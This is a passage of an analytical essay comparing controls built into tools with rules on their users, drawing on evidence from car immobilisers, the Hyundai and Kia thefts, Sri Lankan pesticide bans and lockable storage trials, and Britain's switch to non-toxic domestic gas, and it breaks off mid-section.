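# When regulating the artifact beats regulating the user: evidence from other industries, and what it implies for AI developers and deployers

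## What it means to regulate the tool rather than its user

A government that wants less car theft can act on the thief or on the car. Both kinds of rule apply in the Netherlands. Section 310 of the Dutch Criminal Code, in the 2012 English text hosted by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, sets a prison term of up to four years for theft. The European Commission's *Commission Directive 95/56/EC* (1995) requires manufacturers to fit every new passenger car with an immobiliser, a device that keeps the engine from running without the right key. The prison term reduces theft only if it changes what a would-be thief decides to do, whereas the immobiliser works even on a thief who has already decided to steal the car, without anyone having to catch him.

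An artifact-level control is a duty on whoever makes or sells a tool, and it takes effect whatever the user intends. A user-level control is a rule for the person who holds or uses the tool, such as a licence, a storage duty or a criminal penalty. Regulators have faced the choice between the two with pesticides, the ingredients of illegal drugs, opioid painkillers, guns, printers and laboratory-made DNA. *Modes of prevention*, from the Police Foundation, a British policing think tank, draws a similar distinction. It treats limiting access to "targets, tools, information and skills" as one way to prevent crime and stronger legal deterrence as another. The two distinctions don't match exactly, because a gun licence limits access to a tool but binds the person who wants the gun.

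The question arises for AI because the company that trains a model (the developer) is often not the organisation that uses it in a product or decision (the deployer), and neither may be the person who misuses it. Legislators therefore have to choose which of them to place a duty on. Older industries have tried several of these options and measured the results.

### Block, gate, mark and removal

Artifact-level controls come in four kinds. A block, such as the immobiliser or a "smart" gun that fires only for its owner, is built into the tool and prevents a harmful use. A gate makes the supplier check the buyer or the order before handing over the tool, as when a pharmacist must see identification before selling certain cold medicines. A mark leaves a trace on the tool's output so that investigators can find the user later; some colour printers, for example, encode their serial number in tiny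 dots on every page. A removal withdraws the hazardous version of a product from sale, as a ban on a highly toxic pesticide does.

Criminologists have grouped some of these before. *Twenty five techniques of situational prevention*, a list from the POP Center, an American centre for problem-oriented policing, has an entry headed "Control tools/weapons". Its examples are smart guns, disabling stolen phones, and limits on selling spray paint to juveniles. The first two are blocks and the third is a gate.

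Removal resembles a strategy from public health. In 1973 the American physician William Haddon published ten strategies for preventing injury, the first of which was to avoid creating the hazard. Runyan and Baker, in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, suggest all-terrain vehicles, certain handguns and dangerous toys as candidates for this strategy. They point out that people often assume such products are inevitable, when a society could stop making them.

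Gates combine regulation of the tool with regulation of the user. They resemble user-level controls because the supplier must check facts about the buyer, such as his age, whether he holds a licence, or what he wants a chemical for. They also often depend on a user-level rule, since a shop cannot check a licence that no law requires. But the duty falls on the supplier. A shop that sells without asking has broken the rule even if the buyer turns out to be harmless, while a shop that asks properly and is deceived has not.

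When it is unclear whether a rule regulates the tool or the user, it helps to ask whom an inspector would fine. A law that requires farmers to keep pesticide in a locked box regulates the user, despite the hardware, because the farmer has to lock it. A gate, which combines the two kinds of regulation, also has a practical weakness. Its success depends on what a supplier can find out about a stranger in a short time, and the supplier loses a sale whenever it turns a buyer away.

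### Haddon's passive and active protection

Injury researchers also distinguish passive from active protection, a distinction that cuts across the one between tool and user. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) calls protection passive when it works without the individual's cooperation, and active when the individual has to do something. In its example, a city that purifies its drinking water protects everyone who turns on a tap, while a city that tells residents to boil their water protects only those who do. In a car, the airbag is passive and the seat belt is active, because the occupant has to fasten the belt on every trip.

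They preferred passive protection wherever it was feasible, and they drew much of their evidence from attempts to get Americans to wear seat belts:

- Researchers broadcast professionally made television messages on one of two cable systems in the same community. Belt use did not rise. The campaign would have cost about seven million dollars nationally.
- Carmakers added a buzzer and a warning light to 1972 models. These had no substantial effect, and most people found ways around them.
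- Starter locks in 1974 models kept the engine from starting until the front-seat occupants had gone through a sequence that included handling the belts. In early results about half the drivers wore belts, against a quarter in cars without the lock.

The starter lock was an artifact-level control, since the manufacturer built it in and it applied to every driver. It still left almost half the drivers unbelted, because they had to buckle up themselves each time. So a duty on the maker does not guarantee passive protection. *Passive vs. Active = Life vs. Death* (1975), a paper from the Society of Automotive Engineers, criticised carmakers for too often using active measures where safety standards left them the choice. Legislators who want passive protection have to write it into the duty. The immobiliser directive does this by requiring the device to set itself "without supplementary action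 from the driver".

User-level rules are nearly always active. The farmer has to lock the box every evening, and the gun owner has to lock the safe. The line between active and passive measures is not always clear. *Environmental measures to improve pedestrian safety in low- and middle-income countries*, a review of road-safety studies, counts traffic lights at crossings as passive but notes that their effect varied with how well road users complied. Gates are also a mixed case, since they require little of the public but a clerk has to act at every sale.

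Haddon's idea also carries over less well from accidents to crime, because a thief wants to defeat an immobiliser and can learn how, whereas no driver wants to defeat his own airbag. The Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Motor Vehicle Safety Regulations (Theft Protection)* (2025) explains a proposed update to Canada's standards partly by thieves' shift from screwdrivers and wire cutters to electronic tools. A passive control against misuse requires no effort from the owner, but the people it is meant to stop can adapt, so there is reason to expect its effect to wear off in a way that a guardrail's does not.

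### A yardstick for every case

Four quantities decide how much harm an artifact-level control prevents. Multiplying them gives a rough estimate:

share of harm prevented ≈ s × c × b × (1 − d)

Here s is the share of the harm that involves the tool, coverage (c) is the share of the tools in use that carry the control, and b is how often the control works when present. Displacement (d) is the share of the prevented harm that returns through another tool, place or supplier.

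An invented example shows the arithmetic. A city counts 1,000 pieces of graffiti a year, and vandals make 600 of them with spray paint, so s is 0.6. The city orders paint shops to check buyers, but only half the cans in use come from shops within its limits, so c is 0.5. That leaves 300 pieces which the rule can touch. The check stops the vandal eight times in ten, so b is 0.8 and the rule prevents 240 pieces at first. A quarter of those come back, because some vandals switch to marker pens and others drive to the next town, so d is 0.25. The city ends up with 180 fewer pieces of graffiti, or 18 per cent of the total:

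0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.18

Each step looks fairly effective, but the combined result is still modest because the factors multiply. It therefore makes sense to improve the smallest factor first. A perfect check at the counter (b = 1) would raise the result from 18 to 22.5 per cent, whereas applying the rule to every can (c = 1) would double it to 36 per cent.

Coverage probably matters even more than that, because it also affects displacement. If every nearby shop checks its buyers, a refused vandal has fewer other places to go. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) makes a similar point about cars, that an optional device would probably reduce thieves' alternatives more slowly than a compulsory one. If full coverage in the invented city also cut d from 0.25 to 0.1, the result would be about 43 per cent.

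Coverage also takes longer to build when the tool lasts longer. Baker and Haddon noted that new models make up a very small part of all cars on the road, so it takes many years for most cars to have a device such as a starter lock or an airbag. Spray cans run out in weeks, so a rule on cans could approach full coverage within a season, while a rule on new cars or new guns starts with coverage close to zero.

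What counts as "working" depends on the kind of control. For a block, b is the proportion of harmful attempts that the tool refuses, and for a gate it is the proportion of harmful buyers whom the supplier turns away. A removal has a b near 1, because a product that is gone cannot do harm, and most of the uncertainty is in c, because old stock stays in sheds and cupboards. Marks are harder to fit because they prevent nothing at the time, so b has to stand for the harm that people avoid for fear of being traced, or cannot repeat because investigators traced them. A mark therefore depends on police work much as a criminal penalty does.

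Van Ours and Vollaard distinguish three ways a thief can respond to an immobiliser without giving up. He can get past the device (tactical displacement), look for a car without one (target displacement), or turn to another crime, such as motorcycle theft (crime type displacement). In the formula, the first response counts against b, because the control was there and failed, and the other two count towards d. Counting the same theft under both would make the control look worse than it is.

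They also note that displacement, where it occurs, is often limited, since a thief who has mastered one method needs time and money to take up another. A measure can also reduce crime at nearby places and times that it did not target, which *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, calls "diffusion of benefit". In the formula, this makes d negative and raises the result.

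The formula gives only a rough estimate. It treats the four factors as independent, and people who intend harm are not a random sample of buyers. If the city's most active vandals already bought their paint at shops outside the rule, the control might cover half of all cans but far fewer than half of those used for graffiti. The estimate also depends on which harm is measured. A ban on one pesticide may affect a large share of pesticide poisonings but only a small share of all suicides, and an evaluation can report either share.

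### The cost to lawful users, and what "beats" requires

The formula's largest omission is the burden on lawful users, who face refusals, delays, expense and loss of privacy. Most buyers of most tools are lawful, so small error rates add up. Suppose the shops in the invented city sell 50,000 cans a year to lawful buyers and wrongly refuse one in fifty. That makes 1,000 wrongful refusals for 180 fewer pieces of graffiti, not counting the time buyers spend showing identification or the records shops keep on them. The immobiliser burdens lawful users far less. Van Ours and Vollaard cite an estimated cost of at most 50 euros per car and note that the driver only has to take out the key. Two controls with the same score can therefore deserve opposite verdicts. The formula also weighs every incident equally, so it can overrate a control that stops many small harms but lets the few grave ones through.

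A good score also doesn't show that regulating the tool beats regulating the user, because the user-level rule needs a score too. If the invented city could prevent 100 pieces of graffiti by spending the same money on patrols and fines, the shop rule is the better choice. If it could prevent 300 that way, the shop rule still works but is the wrong choice. Baker and Haddon make the general point that the saying "It's worth it, if it saves just one life" is false whenever the same resources could save more than one.

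Governments rarely regulate only the tool or only the user. Theft was a crime long before anyone built an immobiliser, so the comparison is between adding a control to the tool and adding something to the existing rules on users, such as longer sentences or more police. Governments often do both within a few years, which makes it hard to attribute a result to either. Canada made immobilisers compulsory in 2007. In 2010 its parliament added a separate offence of motor vehicle theft to Justice Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), with a maximum of ten years in prison and, for a third conviction on indictment, a minimum of six months. A fall in Canadian car theft after 2010 could be due to either change, both, or something else.

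Van Ours and Vollaard observe that most of what economists know about crime policy concerns punishing or rehabilitating offenders, while studies of built-in protection have tended to be small or descriptive. Comparisons of the two approaches will therefore often rest on separate studies from different places and years, which are weaker evidence than a single study that tested both.

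## Engine immobilisers in cars

Thieves used to steal many cars by hot-wiring them, which means breaking the ignition lock and starting the engine without a key. An electronic immobiliser keeps the engine from starting unless the car's electronics recognise a code carried in the key, even if the lock is broken. Van Ours and Vollaard cite reports that devices built to the European standard were close to impossible to beat in their first years. Thieves who still wanted a modern car had to haul it away on a truck or steal its key from a showroom, a jacket in a restaurant or the owner's home.

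Manufacturers began selling immobilisers around 1990, mostly on expensive models. The European directive of November 1995 required one in every new passenger car by October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20 per cent in 1994 to 100 per cent in 1998. Australia introduced a similar rule in 2001 and Canada did so later, while the United States left the decision to manufacturers. By 2010 almost nine in ten cars on Dutch roads had an immobiliser, compared with about a third of those on American roads.

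### The start date as a natural experiment

Dutch vehicle theft fell by 70 per cent between 1995 and 2008, according to *Will an immobilizer save your car from being stolen?* (Ferapontov, 2020), a blog post from the security company Kaspersky. That figure alone does not show how much immobilisers contributed. Theft had soared in the early 1990s, partly because of the fall of the Iron Curtain, and might have dropped back anyway. Central locking and alarms were also becoming more common. Comparing owners who chose an immobiliser with owners who didn't would not isolate its effect either, since people tend to buy security when they have a reason to worry.

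The rule's start date offered a way round this problem, because whether a car had an immobiliser depended on the year it was made, not on how dangerous its owner's street was. Immobilisers went from uncommon to universal in about four years, while other security features spread gradually, so a sudden change in theft rates between cars made one year and the next is probably due to the immobiliser. Economists call this a natural experiment because an outside event sorts cars into two groups, much as a researcher would.

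Van Ours and Vollaard took the Dutch registry's record of every car stolen from 1995 to 2008 and followed 24 models, from the Renault Twingo to the BMW 5 Series. They grouped the cars by model, age and calendar year, which gave 3,597 theft rates, and estimated an equation of this form:

ln(theft rate) = β × I + year + age + model + year of manufacture

I is the share of the group that had an immobiliser as standard, and β measures the immobiliser's effect on theft. The other terms account for differences in theft by calendar year, car age, model and year of manufacture. The immobiliser's effect can be separated from that of the year of manufacture only because manufacturers made immobilisers standard at different times on different models, for example in 1995 on the Volkswagen Golf and in 1998 on the Ford Escort.

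The first estimate of β, −0.72, compares protected with unprotected cars. It overstates the benefit because some thieves switched to unprotected cars, which were fairly easy to spot. Dutch licence plates reveal a car's age, and some models changed shape around the time the device became standard. Peugeot, for example, replaced the 205, which never had the device as standard, with the 206 in 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard therefore also checked theft of the older cars, and found that it rose by 0.26 on the same scale once protected cars came on the market. Allowing for that rise leaves −0.46, so more than a third of the gap between the two groups came from thefts that had moved to older cars. The researchers found no sign of a shift to motorcycles, whose theft rate had been falling since at least 1995.

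### Why the estimate moved from 50 to 40 per cent

The working paper reads −0.46 as a 46 per cent fall in theft and rounds it to 50. In the version that the *Economic Journal* published, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), the figure is 40 per cent, again after allowing for displacement. Part of the difference may be arithmetic. The equation works with the logarithm of the theft rate, and a change in a logarithm is close to a percentage only when it is small. The exact conversion of −0.46 is

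e^(−0.46) − 1 = −0.37

or a fall of 37 per cent, which is near the published figure. The same conversion turns −0.72 into 51 per cent. Revisions to the data or the model may have contributed too. In any case the margin of error is wider than the gap between the two versions: the working paper's standard error of 0.14 is compatible with a fall anywhere from about a sixth to about a half.

The cost per theft follows from the same number. Before the rule, thieves took about 0.5 per cent of Dutch cars each year, and a car lasts about 14.5 years. A 40 per cent cut therefore prevents

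0.005 × 14.5 × 0.40 = 0.029

thefts per car, or one theft for every 34 cars. At 50 euros a device, that is about 1,700 euros per theft averted. (The working paper's 46 per cent gave 1,500.) The estimates of what a stolen car costs society that van Ours and Vollaard cite run from 5,000 to 12,000 euros, so the rule would still pay for itself if its true effect were only half as large.

The benefit varied by type of car. The working paper's estimates, with the logarithms converted as above, imply that theft fell by about half for city cars and small economy cars, by somewhat more than a quarter for mid-range cars, and by about 15 per cent for executive cars, though that last estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Van Ours and Vollaard think this is because people looking for a joyride or a way home after a night out take cheap cars off the street and give up when one won't start,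 while professionals want expensive cars and have time to prepare.

Hardly any owners would have bought this protection themselves. In a 2005 Dutch survey, almost 90 per cent of car owners had no security device beyond what came with the car, and at most one in ten older cars for sale in 2012 had an immobiliser. Van Ours and Vollaard argue that this is because theft is too rare for most people to learn from experience, which is their main case for a duty on manufacturers. Their earlier paper, *Does regulation of built-in security reduce crime?* (2011), studied a similar duty, a Dutch rule on security in new homes. It also treated the rule as a natural experiment, since the rule applied by date of construction and not by risk.

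### Hyundai and Kia without the device

Most manufacturers put immobilisers in the cars they sold in the United States, although no law required it. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reports that immobilisers were standard on 62 per cent of models from makers other than Hyundai and Kia in model year 2000. By 2015 the share was 96 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for Hyundai and Kia. Used Car News' *AG Coalition Settles with Kia, Hyundai* notes that the same Hyundai and Kia models had immobilisers when sold in Canada and Europe.

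Despite this gap, theft claims on the two brands stayed close to the national average until 2020, when videos on social media spread a simple way of starting the cars without a key. The Highway Loss Data Institute (2021), an American nonprofit that collects insurers' data, estimated that Hyundai and Kia theft claims were more than 30 times higher in 2021 than in 2019 in Wisconsin, and more than ten times higher in Colorado. Claims kept rising until mid-2023. The cars most at risk reached more than 37 theft claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years (one vehicle year is one car insured for one year), while the average across all makers never reached three. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2025) links the thefts to other crimes and to deaths.

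*Hyundais and Kias Are Harder To Steal Now* (Collins, 2025) recounts that Hyundai and Kia blamed lax policing in court. Policing may have affected the overall level of theft, but it cannot easily explain why these two brands were stolen so much more than others, since the same police and criminal penalties protected every car. The comparison shows that existing enforcement did not make up for the missing immobilisers, but it doesn't show what longer sentences or more arrests would have achieved.

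The American experience also suggests that a block's value can stay hidden for a long time. An analyst looking at Hyundai and Kia theft claims in 2019 would have concluded that the immobiliser hardly mattered, because few thieves yet knew how easy the cars were to steal.

### A repair that depended on owners

In February 2023 the two companies began offering a free software update. An updated car starts only with a key in the ignition and has a window sticker to deter thieves. The protection switches on only if the driver locks the doors with the key fob, so it is active in Haddon's terms, whereas a factory immobiliser is passive.

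The best measurement comes from the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), which compares 2023 and 2024 claims for updated cars with those for eligible cars that had not been updated. It adjusts for the model, the state, how built-up the area is, and the driver's age, sex and marital status. Updated cars had 46 per cent fewer theft claims of all kinds and 52 per cent fewer claims for theft of the whole car. They also had 50 per cent more vandalism claims, probably because thieves broke in before finding that the car would not start. Owners of updated cars therefore often kept the car but still had to pay for repairs.

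The estimate may be too high because owners who get the update may also park more carefully, which the adjustments don't capture. It may also be too low because thieves seem to have lost interest in the whole group of cars, so theft of cars without the update fell too and the gap between the groups narrowed. IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024) reports an earlier analysis that found a 53 per cent reduction in theft claims.

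Coverage was the larger weakness. By December 2024, almost two years after the launch, only 41 per cent of eligible Hyundais and 40 per cent of eligible Kias had the free update. With a 46 per cent reduction in theft claims on updated cars, that coverage implies a direct reduction of about 19 per cent across eligible Hyundais. Even in the District of Columbia, where uptake among insured Hyundais was as high as anywhere, the direct effect would be only about a third. Yet claims on these cars fell by about 70 per cent from their mid-2023 peak, so most of the fall must have come from something other than the software's direct effect on the cars that had it. The Highway Loss Data Institute suggests that awareness of the update deterred attempts on other cars too. The fading of a social-media craze, arrests and owners' own precautions may also have contributed.

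Theft was also falling nationally, from about 127 to 97 thefts per 100,000 residents between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). But at the end of 2024 the eligible models still had ten or eleven theft claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years, compared with fewer than two for all makers.

Measured results for purely user-level responses are scarce. Collins still recommends a steering-wheel lock to people who park where theft is common, but doesn't estimate how much it helps. Van Ours and Vollaard mention research on publicity campaigns against car theft but give no results from it. They call the immobiliser's effect large compared with what economists know about other crime policies, and cite evidence that longer sentences bring diminishing returns, but they don't compare the costs of the two. The strongest evidence on relying on owners is probably the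 uptake of the update. Hyundai and Kia offered this free repair to people with an obvious reason to want it, and after almost two years it had reached two cars in five.

### Lawsuits in place of a rule

Because no American regulation required immobilisers, owners, states, cities and insurers went to court. Hyundai and Kia settled the owners' class action in 2023 for $200 million, covering about nine million vehicles, according to the trade magazine F&I and Showroom. The court entered final judgment in October 2024, according to *Hyundai / Kia Car Theft Defect Class-Action Lawsuit* (2022), a web page by the owners' law firm, Hagens Berman.

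The states wanted a better repair than the software, which they alleged thieves could and did bypass easily (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia*). The companies had a sturdier fix, a zinc-reinforced sleeve that protects the ignition lock, but the D.C. Attorney General's Office says they at first offered it only for the roughly 20 per cent of cars that could not take the software. In December 2025 the companies reached a $9 million settlement with 35 states and the District of Columbia (*AGs Settle Two Car Manufacturer Multistates at the End of 2025*, a law firm's 2026 summary). They agreed to offer the sleeve free for a year to owners of all the affected cars, and to put an immobiliser or its equivalent in every future car they sell in the United States. The states obtained by settlement roughly what the European directive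 had required since 1998, but only from two companies.

In September 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit revived claims by about 200 insurers against the Korean parent companies, as Santiago (2026) reports in *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents*. The ruling concerned only whether American courts have jurisdiction, and it left part of that question open. The judges relied partly on the fact that the companies had fitted immobilisers as standard in Canada but left them out of the same models for the American market. The litigation could cost $1 billion, according to the headline of Leong (2026), *Kia And Hyundai's Theft Mess Could Turn Into A $1B Legal Pileup*. The same month Kansas City settled its own suit for an undisclosed sum, which will go to the city's violence prevention fund, according to Brooks (2026), *Kansas City, Missouri,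 to use Hyundai, Kia settlement proceeds for violence prevention*.

Whether the threat of such suits could replace a rule depends on how much a company expects to pay. The owners' settlement comes to about $22 per car, less than half the Dutch estimate of 50 euros for an immobiliser. A company that expected to pay only that would have saved money by leaving the device out. If the insurers won a billion dollars, the total would be well over $100 per car, and fitting the device would have been cheaper. Both figures leave out legal fees, repair campaigns and lost sales. Either way, the money arrives years after the thefts and does nothing for people hit by stolen cars.

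### Thieves who learned to beat it

Even a good immobiliser does not stop every thief. About ten years after immobilisers appeared, Dutch thieves found that they could reprogram a car's electronics and start the engine without the original key. Organised thieves could also attack the radio link between key and car in keyless models, which start when they detect the key nearby. These methods need equipment and technical knowledge, so they are of little use to teenage joyriders, but a gang that steals to order can spread the cost over many cars.

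In the Dutch data, the immobiliser's effect stayed roughly constant for cars built up to ten years after it became standard. Those data end in 2008, so they cover little of the electronic theft that followed. The 24 models also include no sports cars, large luxury cars or SUVs. Australian figures show that immobilisers could become less effective and still be useful. According to the trade report *Car thieves immobilised*, 23 per cent of cars stolen in Australia had an immobiliser that met the national standard, but such cars were still less than a third as likely to be stolen as cars without one.

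Thieves' adaptation has therefore probably reduced the benefit of immobilisers most for expensive cars, where the Dutch estimates showed the smallest initial benefit, while cheap cars have kept most of theirs. If so, the lasting reduction would be larger in the number of thefts than in the value of what thieves take.

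## Pesticide bans and locked storage boxes

Sri Lanka tried both approaches to preventing suicide. Its government banned the most toxic farm pesticides, and researchers later gave about 20,000 households a lockable box for their pesticides. Researchers have measured the results of both.

Sri Lanka's suicide rate rose from about 17 per 100,000 people in 1977 to 47 in 1995, one of the highest rates in the world, according to *Policymaking 'under the radar'*, a case study of the country's pesticide regulation. Pesticides accounted for about four in five suicides there in the mid-1990s.

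### Withdrawing the most toxic products

The World Health Organization (WHO) grades pesticides by toxicity and puts the most dangerous in Class I. Sri Lanka banned its first Class I products in the mid-1980s and the last in 1995. Farmers still needed to control insects, so many switched to an insecticide graded as less toxic, which caused a new wave of deaths until the government banned it too in 1998. *Do Targeted Bans of Insecticides to Prevent Deaths from Self-Poisoning* (Manuweera, Eddleston and colleagues, 2008) recounts this episode and notes that the replacement was singled out by data on actual poisonings and would not have been by its official toxicity grade.

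The government used such data for its next round of bans. Three products had caused about three-quarters of the deaths in a large study of hospital patients, and from 2008 the government phased them out by cutting permitted imports by a third each year.

Suicides fell by 44 per cent after the first bans, with 3,772 fewer in 2005 than in 1995. David Gunnell and his colleagues linked the fall to the import restrictions, according to a University of Bristol press release (2007). Over thirty years, the decline matched pesticide regulation more closely than it matched employment, divorce, total pesticide use or the civil war. Other researchers have also credited better transport and medical care.

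Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, studied the second round. They took police records of suicides, estimated the trend from 2001 to 2010, and projected it forward to see how many deaths to expect without the bans. Between 2011 and 2015 the rate of pesticide suicide halved, from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000, and the total rate fell by about a fifth, from 18.3 to 14.3. Part of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because the rate was already declining. Compared with the projection, 2015 had:

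- 937 fewer pesticide suicides
- 394 more suicides by other means
- 495 fewer suicides overall, with a margin of error from 191 to 828

The figures don't add up exactly because each comes from a separate model. Taken at face value, they imply displacement of about 0.47, since 495 is 53 per cent of 937. But the observed rate of suicide by other means barely changed, from 9.9 to 10.1 per 100,000. The 394 extra deaths appear because the model projected that this rate would keep falling. Some people may have switched methods, or the earlier decline may have stalled for other reasons. Either way, deaths by other means did not replace about half or more of the prevented deaths.

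Knipe and colleagues considered several other explanations. Total pesticide use fell for a few years but began to recover in 2013, while pesticide suicides kept falling. Health care improved and unemployment declined, but both changed gradually and so do not easily explain a sudden drop. The study still has the weakness of any before-and-after comparison in one country, and nobody has checked how reliable the police records are.

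### Locked boxes in 180 villages

Pesticide manufacturers, the WHO and the International Association for Suicide Prevention had all promoted locked storage, based on small pilots showing that farmers liked the boxes. *Highly hazardous pesticides*, a 2017 University of Bristol press release, describes safer storage as the industry's preferred remedy. Safer storage appeals to manufacturers because they can keep selling the same products.

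*Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning* (Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2017) reports the first trial large enough to test the idea. The trial randomly assigned 180 rural villages to two equal groups. In one group, of 27,091 households, every household that farmed or had recently kept pesticides received a box. The other group, of 26,291 households, carried on as usual. The researchers had spent four years developing the box with local communities, and they checked that households had installed it. After that they relied on posters and a reminder at farmers' meetings every six months, because no national programme could afford to keep visiting every home.

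For three years, staff who did not know which villages had boxes collected cases from hospitals, police and coroners. They counted every pesticide self-poisoning among people aged 14 or over, fatal or not:

| | Villages with boxes | Villages without |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticide self-poisonings | 611 | 641 |
| Rate per 100,000 person-years | 293.3 | 318.0 |
| Suicide deaths, all methods | 82 | 67 |

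(A person-year is one person followed for one year.) The rate was 7 per cent lower in the villages with boxes, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 20 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a reduction of one-third, and the result rules out an effect that large but not a small benefit. Chance could also explain the higher number of deaths in the villages with boxes.

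Pearson and colleagues conclude that household storage is unlikely to work and that governments should withdraw highly hazardous pesticides instead. They call storage "very active" prevention, in Haddon's sense, because families would have to keep it up for the rest of their lives. After three years, 53 per cent of surveyed households in the villages that had boxes were locking their pesticides away at least sometimes.

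But the boxes may have failed mainly for reasons other than neglect. Only 61 per cent of the surveyed households still stored pesticides, and almost nine in ten of those locked them up at least sometimes, compared with about one in ten in the comparison villages. The boxes were also no more effective in the first year than in the third. A lock can do little to protect someone who holds the key, and it does nothing about pesticides kept elsewhere or newly bought.

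The comparison with the bans has limits. The trial is stronger evidence than a national time series because villages were assigned boxes at random, but it measured poisonings, while the studies of the bans mostly measured deaths. It also ran from 2011 to 2016, when the second round of bans was taking effect in both groups of villages, so it tested what boxes add in a country already removing its most dangerous products.

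Governments have also restricted who may buy pesticides. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries and found that bans reduced pesticide suicides more often than occupational licences did. Britain began requiring a licence for one concentrated weedkiller in 1972, and annual suicides involving it rose from between five and ten in 1971 to 30 in 1977. Finland introduced a licence for an insecticide in 1960, and suicides with that product had fallen by about four-fifths by 1973, although the total suicide rate rose.

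Shops can also refuse to sell pesticides to customers at high risk of self-poisoning. *Vendor-based restrictions on pesticide sales to prevent pesticide self-poisoning* describes a pilot in Sri Lanka that gave 28 pesticide sellers two hours of training in recognising these customers. Three months later, 60 per cent of the sellers reported having refused such a customer, up from 12 per cent. At most a fifth of the people who poison themselves with pesticides in South Asia buy them for that purpose, so even perfect screening by sellers would miss most cases. The pilot was too small to show any effect on suicide rates.

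### Britain's change of gas

The best-known evidence that removing a hazard can lower total suicides comes from Britain, where homes once used a poisonous gas made from coal. Suppliers gradually made the gas less toxic, then replaced it with natural gas. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that domestic gas accounted for 40 per cent of suicides in England and Wales in 1963 and almost none by 1975. Over the same years, annual suicides by all methods fell from 5,714 to 3,693, while they rose in most other European countries.

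Forty per cent of 5,714 is about 2,290 gas deaths, and total suicides fell by 2,021. If nothing else had changed, other methods would have replaced only about 12 per cent of the gas deaths. But other things did change, and researchers have disagreed about how much they mattered. *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71* (Kreitman, 1976) showed that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the gas became less toxic. Kreitman judged that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have produced this pattern. He also found that suicide by other methods generally rose, sharply in some groups. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, a later study, notes that the British switch to other methods was most apparent among women and younger men.

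Scotland is a difficult case for the view that displacement is small. According to figures collected by Lim and colleagues, gas accounted for about 46 per cent of Scottish suicides in 1962, a larger share than in England and Wales. By 1975 gas suicides had almost disappeared, but the total suicide rate had fallen by only 10 per cent. If all the additional deaths by other means count as displacement, they offset about three-quarters of the fall in gas deaths.

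Clark and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, argued that suicide was becoming more common in Scotland and the Netherlands for unrelated reasons, which hid the effect of the safer gas. They conceded that their data could not rule out displacement. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, suggested unemployment as one possible reason. Between 1955 and 1980, suicide by means other than gas had a correlation of 0.88 with unemployment. Two series that both rise over several decades will often correlate, so this is suggestive at best. If unemployment was pushing suicide up, the fall in the British total understates the effect of the safer gas.

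International comparisons support the idea that something else was raising the rates. Total suicides rose after the gas became safer in the Netherlands (by 31 per cent), Belgium (34 per cent), West Germany (12 per cent), Japan (20 per cent) and Australia (17 per cent). Displacement alone cannot explain these increases, because even if everyone had switched to another method, the total would have stayed the same. In Belgium, gas had accounted for less than 5 per cent of suicides before the change.

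Lim and colleagues looked for displacement more systematically across 29 restrictions on gas, pesticides and medicines. They found no significant relationship between the change in suicide by the restricted method and the change in suicide by other methods. The test is weak, though, because rates for other methods varied between countries by more than the reduction from a typical restriction, which could easily hide partial switching. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), an overview of 20 systematic reviews, does report evidence of switching after the gas changes, but rates 12 of the reviews as critically low in quality.

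### Why a brief crisis limits displacement

The usual explanation for limited displacement is that suicidal crises are often short. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means*, a 2011 review, adds that people seem to prefer a particular method. If that method is unavailable, many will not look for another before the crisis passes. A restriction can therefore work simply by delaying an attempt.

A ban can also work when people do switch, because the alternative may be less dangerous. *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* (Rubbo, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 5 per cent of people who self-harm later die by suicide, so someone who survives one crisis is unlikely to die by suicide later.

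Sri Lankan hospital records suggest that much of the benefit came from more people surviving self-poisoning. Manuweera and colleagues report that after the bans of the 1990s, hospitals in one province admitted as many pesticide patients as before, but significantly fewer people died. Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues (2024), in *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka*, followed 79,780 patients at ten hospitals through the second round of bans. The proportion of self-poisonings that involved pesticides fell by 18 per cent, and some patients, mainly young men, had taken other substances instead. The risk of death among pesticide patients fell by 67 per cent. Displacement was therefore a smaller problem than it might seem, because many of the attempts that continued were no longer fatal.

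Between 2013 and 2016 the government restricted four much less toxic products for reasons unrelated to poisoning. In the same records, the proportion of pesticide cases did not fall, and the risk of death among pesticide patients rose, though it stayed below its level before 2008. Perhaps farmers replaced some of the restricted products with more toxic ones. This result is less certain because the hospitals were recruiting fewer patients by then, but it suggests that restricting a safer product can do harm.

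Clarke and Mayhew thought the British gas case strengthened the argument for preventing crime by removing opportunities. They reasoned that if people do not simply find another way to carry out an act as serious as suicide, thieves may not find another way to steal. The brief-crisis explanation limits this argument, because a suicidal crisis may pass quickly, whereas a professional thief will still want money next week and someone dependent on a drug will need it again tomorrow.

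### Effects on harvests

The bans could hurt farmers, who used the pesticides lawfully, and some agronomists and the pesticide industry had warned of smaller harvests and higher prices. The two products Sri Lanka banned in 1995 had made up 60 to 75 per cent of its imports of their chemical family in the late 1980s.

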